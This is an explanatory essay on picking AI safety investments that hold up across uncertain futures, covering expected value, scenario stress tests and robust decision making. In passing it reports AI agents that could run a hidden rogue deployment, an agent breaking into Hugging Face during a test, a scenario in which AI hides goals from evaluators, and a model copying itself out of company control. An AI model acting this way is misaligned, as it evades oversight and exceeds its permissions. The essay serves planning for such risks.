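# How to choose AI safety investments that stay worthwhile across different futures

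## What is a safety investment, and how far can AI futures differ?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety investment is money, staff time, computing power or political effort that someone spends now to reduce later harm from AI. The spender cannot yet know the conditions in which that harm might occur. A foundation that starts a five-year research programme in 2026 is betting, explicitly or not, on how capable AI will be in 2031, who will be using it and which laws its makers will have to obey.

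Planners of water supply, transport and energy have long had to choose investments that stay worthwhile when such bets go wrong. They have spent more than two decades building methods for testing a plan against many possible futures, because a reservoir, for example, has to serve for generations in a climate nobody can predict. Some people who fund and study AI safety now reason the same way.

### The main kinds of safety investment

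Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or to detect when they don't. In a typical project, they study a model's internal computations to try to find deception that its written answers would not reveal.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026 after getting access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

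Security work makes models harder to steal or tamper with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

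Verification tools let the parties to an agreement check on each other, so the tools go unused without an agreement. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would need a way to confirm that the other kept to the cap, perhaps a device attached to AI chips or a right to inspect data centres.

Government expertise means having officials who can test AI systems themselves or judge developers' claims about them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do some of this work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments and philanthropists to pay for much more of it. The report comes from the research organisation RAND, and language models drafted it under human direction.

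The last kind improves society's ability to absorb harm. thezvi's *AI #197* describes a joint statement in which the US government and eight large firms, including Apple and Google, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A bank that replaces weak encryption is better protected whether the attacker is an AI system, a criminal using one or a foreign state.

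### How far apart the futures lie

The value of a safety investment depends on three groups of assumptions: capability (what AI systems can do, and how soon), deployment (who uses them, for what, and with how much freedom) and regulation (which rules bind developers and users). A future is one complete combination of assumptions from all three groups. Planners often describe a few futures as scenarios, but these cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

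Informed people's forecasts of AI capability differ by decades. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

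By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster (superforecasters are people with strong forecasting records) chose 2047. Both groups answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

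Some of this gap comes from wording. AI researchers answered two versions of the question in the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the results. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation can be automated, they gave a 50% chance only by 2098, 56 years later. Wording can't explain the whole gap, though. The white-collar milestone of Lifland's group requires AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. The group still considers that milestone more likely before 2028 than the panel considers AGI by 2039.

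The panel also answered before the most influential new evidence appeared. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that is right, Anthropic is already close to the threshold by which it meant to have its security in place. Outsiders can hardly check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

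The effect of deployment is no clearer, even inside the companies that build AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who use its best internal model judged themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined data on real work at two rivals and found that AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores had implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long. Both findings are uncertain, because the Anthropic figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's number himself to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. They may also be compatible, since a researcher can give AI many nine-minute tasks in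 a day.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how large AI's impact on the wider economy would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like that of the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for something smaller. A programme to retrain office workers could be urgent or nearly pointless, depending on which of these happens.

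Regulation differs by place as well as by date. The European Union has had a binding law, the AI Act, in force since 2024. In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 that relies on internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. American rules could soon look very different because the opposition Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what any AI law would look like and think the states may act first.

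*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model's release. But Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, remains in office. In 2028, American developers might need a licence to release a model, or might still be working under a voluntary accord.

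The three groups also interact. Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Political effort on this bill would be worth a good deal in a future where the danger comes from products on sale, but much less in one where it comes from unreleased models.

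### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

The standard way to compare investments whose results depend on the future is expected value: multiply what an investment achieves in each future by the probability of that future, then add up the products. Suppose a funder can pay either for auditing tools or for better security at AI companies. If Congress passes a binding law, a regulator will use the tools and they will prevent 100 units of harm. Without a law they will prevent 10. The security work prevents 40 either way. If the chance of a law is 40%, the expected value of the tools is

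0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46,

which beats the 40 from security.

Now suppose the funder asks for a single forecast instead. The best one is "no law", because that is the likelier outcome. Without a law, security prevents 40 and the tools only 10, so the funder buys security, even though the tools have the higher expected value. The forecast was sound, but the funder planned only for the likeliest future and ignored the 40% chance of a law, which made the tools worth buying.

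A plan can also fail because its probability estimates were poor. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities or has good grounds for them, as an insurer does with a table of deaths by age. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. In the example, the better investment depends on whether the chance of a law is above or below one third, where the two are worth the same. An adviser who puts the chance at 50% will recommend the tools, which then have an expected value of 55. One who puts it at 20% will recommend security, because the expected value of the tools falls to 28. The advisers have no table of past AI laws that could settle which estimate is right.

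AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will transform the world, look much more like this than like insurance. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy. The AI Futures Project's record in 2026 illustrates this. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, the group inferred from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had assigned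 less than 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November. The error may lie in METR's estimate rather than in the model, but a funder has to decide without knowing which.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, so shifting every forecast earlier would not be a safe correction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. Naam compares forecasts with real work and finds the opposite error. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes a later date, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case events take longer.

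There is a serious case that none of this calls for special methods, because one can calculate with a wide probability distribution as with any other. The philosopher Toby Ord makes much of this case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. He also takes an earlier forecast of Kokotajlo's, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and divides it by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord argues that it would be a clear mistake to act as if the next term were certain, to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, or to pick whichever date suits you. Where experts disagree, he thinks it is reasonable to blend their distributions into one. How a funder should then divide its money between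 early and late dates is a separate question.

A funder who buys the auditing tools without naming a probability is still acting as though the chance of a law were above one third.

The choice can depend heavily on how the two advisers' estimates are blended. Equal weights put the chance of a law at 35%, and the tools then prevent more expected harm than security, by 41.5 units to 40. Giving the sceptic 60% of the weight lowers the chance to 32%, and security then prevents more, by 40 to 38.8. The choice has changed because of a judgement about whom to trust, without any new evidence about Congress. The payoffs are guesses too. If the regulator made less use of the tools, so that they prevented 80 units of harm under a law instead of 100, security would be the better choice even at the original 40% chance, by 40 to 38. A distribution over dates or laws, however honest and wide, doesn't cover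 uncertainty about payoffs unless someone adds it.

Sometimes the advisers' disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the tools prevented 45 units of harm even without a law, they would be a better investment than security however likely the law was. The choice is hard when the tipping point falls within the range that informed people defend. For the timing of AI capabilities, that range now runs from next year to the second half of the century.

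## How does a scenario stress test work?

A scenario is a written description of a possible future, either as a story or as a state of the world. In a scenario stress test, planners test an investment against several scenarios chosen to challenge it and look for the point where it stops being worthwhile. A handful of scenarios covers only a few possible futures, so the choice of scenarios limits what the test can find.

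### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Departments across the British government have tested policies against the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office drafted in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety. The office began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to AI's future but that nobody can forecast well. They were AI's capability, who owns it and who can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate.

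The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of five uncertainties, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or contradictory, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

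The office replaced the whole set in June 2026. It now treats job loss as a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers only what is plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond today's. A high score for distribution means many developers compete and the public can get good models cheaply. A high score for security means AI mostly does what its operators intend and misuse is limited.

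| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

None of the scenarios includes new UK government policy, because policymakers need to test new ideas against them. If a scenario already included a British licensing law, nobody could use it to see what passing one would change. The office admits that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible. The more a policy can influence the course of AI, the more this simplification distorts the test. The rule covers only Britain. Augmented Growth includes safety standards agreed among allies, and Take-Off includes a partnership between the US government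 and the leading American companies.

For each scenario, a department asks what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose from it, and what the department would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. An action that comes up in several scenarios becomes a priority.

### One investment in five scenarios

Suppose a government hires a few dozen researchers and buys enough computing power to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. At first, a handful of companies voluntarily let the team test their models before release. The five worlds below come from the Government Office for Science, but the verdicts on this investment only illustrate the method.

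In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI does less damage than people expected. Agents sometimes delete emails by mistake, and attackers can hijack them, but defences generally keep up. If the evaluators looked only for dangerous abilities, they would find few, and a finance ministry might reasonably close the team after several years of reassuring reports. Doubts about reliability and legal liability limit the use of AI in this scenario, so the team could stay useful by testing whether a system is dependable enough for a hospital or a court. That work would also preserve the team's skills in case of a late breakthrough, which the office thinks could find institutions unprepared.

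AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but the danger is much greater. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. The evaluators could easily get the models, but their agreements with a few companies would cover only part of the market, and nobody could recall a model that tested badly after thousands of people had copied it. To be worth its cost, the team would have to test released models with the safeguards removed and then warn the banks, hospitals and power companies that attackers are likely to target.

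This investment does best in Augmented Growth, where AI can do most of what a remote worker does and earlier accidents have pushed allied countries into common safety standards. Someone has to test whether models meet those standards. If each ally used different tests, the evaluators' work would lose much of its value, because a developer could seek approval from the most lenient ally. Agreeing on test methods would fix that, but it would not help with countries suspected of secretly breaking the rules, since their models would never reach the evaluators. Catching those countries takes inspectors and monitoring equipment, which is a different investment.

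In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies supply the leading AI systems. The systems generally work as intended, and most of the harm is economic, with recession-level unemployment and profits flowing abroad. A team of British evaluators could check the products the whole country depends on if the companies allowed it. The companies might refuse, because access to the best systems depends partly on foreign policy and Britain has little to bargain with. A legal right to test, or a testing clause in every large public contract, would protect the team's access if the government secured it before the country became dependent. Even then, finding that a model is safe would not help the people whose work it has taken over. The team could also measure which jobs AI will soon be able to do, to give employment officials some warning.

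The stakes are highest in Take-Off. From 2029 the leading AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it hides goals that it picked up in training. Incidents look isolated, fixes appear to work, and officials who are racing China dismiss the concerns. The US shares its best systems with Britain and its other close intelligence allies only after several months. Evaluators who relied on the model's answers would pass it, even long after it had begun to run critical systems. They would need access during training, methods that examine a model's internal computations, and a commitment from governments to stop if the evaluators raised the alarm, and they would have to ask for these before 2029.

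Evaluation capacity has some use in all five worlds, so a simple pass-or-fail test would favour it. But voluntary access before release is inadequate in three of them. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the remedy includes securing firm access rights early. A government that ran this test would have reason to spend money and political effort on those rights before hiring more testers.

The office also recommends testing against shocks, and one of its examples would directly undermine this investment. Checks agreed with the leading companies might fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. Extra staff would not solve that problem in any scenario.

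In a real exercise with the scenarios, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about whether the results were credible. Dropping the two slow scenarios kept the work manageable, but one of them was Open Frontier, where AI is weaker than in Augmented Growth but cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure far more often. A hospital plan that does well in Augmented Growth could be unprepared for those attacks.

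### One story in which the proposal has to work

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Its method works in the opposite direction, starting from a proposal. The proposal's supporters try to write one plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether every government and company is doing what best serves its own interests. If one of them isn't, the story has to include a reason.

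The group believes that many AI policies fail this test, and it describes six kinds of weakness, including these four. Some proposals have little content, which may be true of a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AI. Some rest on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but it won't help if AI can soon do the new jobs too. Others stop too early, as when a strategist wants to beat China to AGI but has no idea how to use a one-year lead. Others assume goodwill. A treaty's supporters, for example, may forget that the signatories will look for ways out.

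A proposal can also fail to address a scenario's main problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company has to choose between continuing with an AI it may not be able to trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. A law making developers liable for harm would hardly affect that choice.

The sixth weakness is inconsistency, which the group found in its own draft. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a dependable pause would be much harder if the two countries couldn't check on each other, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. So it added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. The finding also changed what the group recommends governments do now. It applies even if the rest of the story doesn't come true, because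 any pause between rivals who distrust each other would run into the same difficulty.

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the rules for writing it. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and obstructs the plan when it has reason to.

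The central policy is a deal in which the two countries control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that the countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They suppose that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By their calculation, that project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. The deal therefore survives cheating for a limited time, and the two governments have to make AI safe within it.

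Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the second figure applies once a deal is in place, the chance of a deal that lasts a decade is only about 2–8%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario leaves out a Washington takeover of the AI companies, although the government would have strong political motives for one.

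In a postscript quoted by the website Algorism, the authors reply that critics should compare the plan with real alternatives, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices. This answers people who find Plan A unattractive, but it doesn't answer Friedman. Assuming a wise government in Washington is a fair way to discover what else the plan would need, such as inspection technology. Whether a funder should pay for that technology depends on how likely such a government is and what the technology would be worth without one.

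### Testing strategies that already exist

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, tested what the European Union is already doing against a single hard future, a fast transition to AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Drawing on about 300 documents, they asked whether Europe's AI strategies had clear goals, enough money, coordination between institutions and the ability to change quickly if AI developed unexpectedly. They call this an assessment of robustness, but it is more about ambition and organisation than performance across many futures.

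The strategies did badly. The EU's five planned computing centres would have about 500,000 advanced chips between them, while OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million by the end of 2025. A €200 billion investment programme contained only about €7 billion of new public money. Responsibility was split among the member states and several departments of the European Commission. Spending and tax decisions can require unanimity, so one government can delay them, as Hungary did with an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. Europe also had too few people who could follow what the most advanced AI can do. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

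Even so, the paper recommends an official inquiry, ideally finished within six months, before any heavy spending, because hundreds of billions of euros for data centres and energy could be wasted if the technology changes direction.

Negele and colleagues also argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows, whereas preparing for slow progress leaves Europe dangerously exposed. But they tested the strategies against only one future. The claim is plausible for a team of government AI experts, who would have useful work even in Slow Burn, but less so for giant data centres, as the paper's own warning about waste suggests. A second test against a slow future would have shown which parts of the preparation keep their value.

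### What a good story can hide

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges it as a danger of writing detailed scenarios. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture, but each detail that could have turned out differently also makes the scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of happening.

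The group's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting points and to favour policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not predictions and gives no probabilities for them. This avoids false precision, but readers may still count the scenarios as if they were equally likely. An investment that works in four of the five does not have an 80% chance of working, because the experts who voted on the original set were asked for variety.

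A story in which a proposal succeeds shows only that success is conceivable, and the people who write it usually want the proposal to succeed. The AI Futures Project concedes the first point. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client can require from every bidder without hiring them all. For a proposal meant to improve matters only a little, the group suggests a further check, which is to write a story in which the proposal makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how much the main forecast had to change to produce it. The group also admits that writing a scenario can make its writers more confident while they are still confused about parts they skipped. It relies on outside readers to notice those gaps, as the reader who asked about a government takeover did.

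A future that nobody wrote is harder to notice. In the Government Office for Science's original set, no scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, partly because the office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future. A plan for shared international testing standards would have looked unpromising in all five scenarios. The 2026 set corrects this with Augmented Growth, but it has no equivalent of the original Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which combined the highest capability with a safety score of 4. The only new scenario with the highest capability has the lowest security, so nobody can use the set to test an investment meant for a world where extremely capable AI behaves well most of the time.

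Another set of scenarios shows how much the selection depends on the judgement of the people making it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Its staff discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre's *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion and have two endings each.

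Staff at the Centre for Future Generations discarded some futures as unrealistic, including an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Britain's Open Frontier scenario is close to this: AI speeds up research without fully automating it, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese camps and state cyberattacks are driving escalation. The Centre also left out the case in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody does great harm with it. Its staff thought that futures with serious misuse would be more useful to policymakers, and they wanted to keep the set small; they did not reject the case as unlikely. A funder who used this set to test a ban on such models would therefore test it only against futures with misuse to prevent.

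The British scenarios have their own gap, which matters for the evaluators. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, and it acknowledges that this could be wrong. A company might build an extraordinarily capable system and use it only for its own research. METR's finding that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment makes that future hard to dismiss. Evaluators with a right to test every model on sale would do well in several of the five scenarios, but they would never see a system that a company kept for internal use.

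Each team addresses the risk that it missed something. The British office doesn't claim that its set is exhaustive, expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, and encourages departments to write their own versions. The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons for discarding combinations and asked 20 experts to look for blind spots. Their comments led it to give its arms race scenario two endings, one with open conflict and one with a long standoff. But scenarios take time to write and read, and there are many possible combinations. Five possible scores on each of six uncertainties make 15,625, many of them incoherent, and that doesn't include variations in the investment's cost or how well it works. Researchers at RAND use a computer to search that many combinations, in a method called robust decision making.

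## How does robust decision making find the futures in which an investment fails?

Robust decision making (RDM) starts with a plan and searches for the conditions that would make it fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND and applied an early version to climate policy in 1996. Analysts use a computer to calculate how the plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, then look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan and test it again.

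People who disagree about the future can work through these steps together, because nobody has to say at the start which future is likely. Someone who expects a strict AI law and someone who expects no law only have to agree that both are possible.

### From a plan to a thousand futures

Suppose a foundation is considering a five-year grant to a team of outside evaluators who would test AI models for dangerous abilities. Before computing anything, its analysts would draw up four lists, as *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) explains.

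Uncertainties are things the foundation can't control. There might be six: how fast AI capability doubles, whether evaluators have a legal right to see unreleased models, how many companies lead the field, how much of their AI those companies use only internally, how many skilled testers the team can hire, and how quickly companies fix what the team finds. Options are things the foundation can do, such as funding a larger or smaller team. Relations are the rules or equations, usually in a computer model, that turn an option and a set of assumptions into a result. Measures define success. The foundation might say that the grant fails if the team finds fewer than half of the dangerous abilities in time for companies to fix them. It could instead say that the grant fails in any future where another use of the money would have done much better.

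The analysts then choose the futures, often by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides the range of each uncertainty into as many equal intervals as there will be runs and takes one value from each interval. With 1,000 runs, the sample covers the whole range of doubling times evenly, while values drawn purely at random may leave gaps.

Even so, the number of runs limits how many uncertainties a study can handle. Torres Lahoz and colleagues use a measure of how densely the runs fill the possible combinations:

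J = n^(1/k),

where n is the number of runs and k the number of uncertainties. Roughly speaking, J is the number of different values of each uncertainty that the runs could test in every combination. The suggested minimum is somewhere between 1.5 and 3. With six uncertainties, 1,000 runs give a J of about 3.2, which is enough. With 20 uncertainties they give only 1.4. Raising that to 1.5 would take about 3,300 runs, and raising it to 3 would take about 3.5 billion. Analysts therefore have to leave most of the world out of the model, just as the authors of scenarios do.

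### What the failures have in common

Suppose the grant fails in 300 of the 1,000 futures. That number alone isn't much help, because it depends on the ranges the analysts happened to choose. If they had included more futures with very fast progress, the count would probably have been higher. The foundation needs to know which conditions produce the failures.

Scenario discovery searches for the conditions under which an investment fails. Analysts look for a region, a simple combination of conditions such as "no legal access and fast progress", that contains many of the failures and few of the successes. They judge the region by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it that are failures.

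| Region | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100% |
| Evaluators have no legal access | 500 | 255 | 51% | 85% |
| No legal access, and capability doubles in under five months | 240 | 192 | 80% | 64% |
| The same, and the team can hire few skilled testers | 100 | 93 | 93% | 31% |

Each added condition raises density and lowers coverage. "No legal access" covers most of the failures but is a poor warning, since the grant succeeds in nearly half of the futures without legal access. The narrowest region is a very reliable warning but misses more than two-thirds of the failures. The analysts might choose the region with two conditions, which is also easy to explain. Torres Lahoz and colleagues count ease of understanding as a third test of a region, usually measured by its number of conditions.

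The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) is a widely used algorithm for finding such regions. It begins with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in what remains. In the example, it might start by removing the 50 futures with the slowest progress. If only five of those were failures, removing them would raise the share of failures from 30% to 31%. The algorithm continues until the region shrinks to a size the analysts have set. It can then set aside the futures in that region and search the rest for another. Another algorithm, CART, uses a decision tree to split all the futures into separate regions. It often scores better on coverage and density, but it may need so many regions that nobody could use them to make a decision.

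The main danger to the grant is the combination of the region's two conditions, fast AI progress and no legal access for evaluators. When evaluators have no legal access but progress is slower, the grant fails in 63 of 260 futures, or 24%. When they do have access, it fails in 45 of 500, or 9%. The foundation can therefore set aside the number of leading companies for now and concentrate on how fast AI is improving and what the law will allow. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is relevant to the first question, and the bills before Congress are relevant to the second.

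The grant fails in 80% of the sampled futures inside the region and 14% of those outside it, but these shares are not forecasts. The region holds 24% of the futures because of how the analysts drew the sample, so that figure doesn't measure how likely the region is. The only probability the foundation has to estimate is the chance that capability will double in under five months while evaluators have no legal access. If it treats the futures within each group as equally likely and accepts a 40% chance of failure, it should make the grant as long as it thinks the region is less than about 39% likely. Two advisers who put that chance at 10% and 30% would therefore both support the grant and don't need to resolve their disagreement.

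The analysts can also try to improve the grant. Suppose the foundation reserves a third of the money for testing released models as an ordinary customer, which requires no one's permission. The analysts run this version through the same 1,000 futures. Failures inside the region fall from 192 to 90, but failures elsewhere rise from 108 to 130 because the main team has less money. The new version fails less often overall but does worse in futures where the original was strong, so whether it is an improvement depends on the rule for ranking options. RDM can work with several such rules.

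The search also leaves 108 failures unexplained. The analysts might find another region among them, perhaps one where companies use their best AI only internally, or they might find no pattern. If they find none, the foundation knows that legal access would not make the grant safe.

### Where greenery fails to calm people

Torres Lahoz and colleagues applied scenario discovery to a much more measurable problem. They wanted to know when planting more greenery in Copenhagen would reduce people's stress. They predicted stress from a street's features, using a model built on emotional responses recorded in an outdoor experiment in Lisbon. They combined this model with detailed data about Copenhagen and used PRIM to search for the conditions in which the greenery would not reduce stress.

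Analysts usually choose all the futures, run the model and then look for regions of failure. Torres Lahoz and colleagues also ran new cases after finding a region, either inside it or along its edges, where extra information helps most. Because each run of a complex city model can take a long time, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical substitute that predicts a result from the results of similar cases.

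More vegetation generally went with less stress, but the effect was weaker in densely built areas, in crowds, and among people with certain psychological traits, such as extraversion. A city can't control its residents' personalities, but it can spend its money on streets where planting is likely to work and try something else on the most crowded ones.

The weak point is the relation between streets and stress. If people in Copenhagen respond to trees differently from people in Lisbon, every run contains the same error, however carefully the team chose the cases. The team at least had measurements of how people respond, whereas an analyst studying AI evaluators has very little data on how companies respond to a worrying test result.

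### Has anyone done this for AI?

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI safety investment. In 2023, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, urged AI governance researchers to adopt these tools. It suggested building a model in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. A computer would search for promising combinations of policies and then test them in tens of thousands of futures. The series gave a rough sketch of how this might work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk, but produced no results.

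Later work has mostly argued for planning under deep uncertainty without running the computations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early and on a growing scale, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. These principles are sensible, but a funder can't tell from them whether a particular grant would stay worthwhile if AI progressed quickly.

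Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making. He argues that under deep uncertainty, parties who plan around a forecast tend either to disagree about the forecast and do nothing, or to agree on one and have their plan fail when it turns out wrong. He thinks AI companies' safety policies have a related weakness, because they contain clear triggers for stricter safeguards within each company but no explicit triggers for some mixed or ambiguous cases. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

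Mengesha does not run a model either, but one of his proposals could help someone who does. He suggests a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. An analyst could use these answers in an RDM model in place of guesses. He acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, because vagueness leaves them free to change course and helps them in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

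### Testing safety spending as a whole

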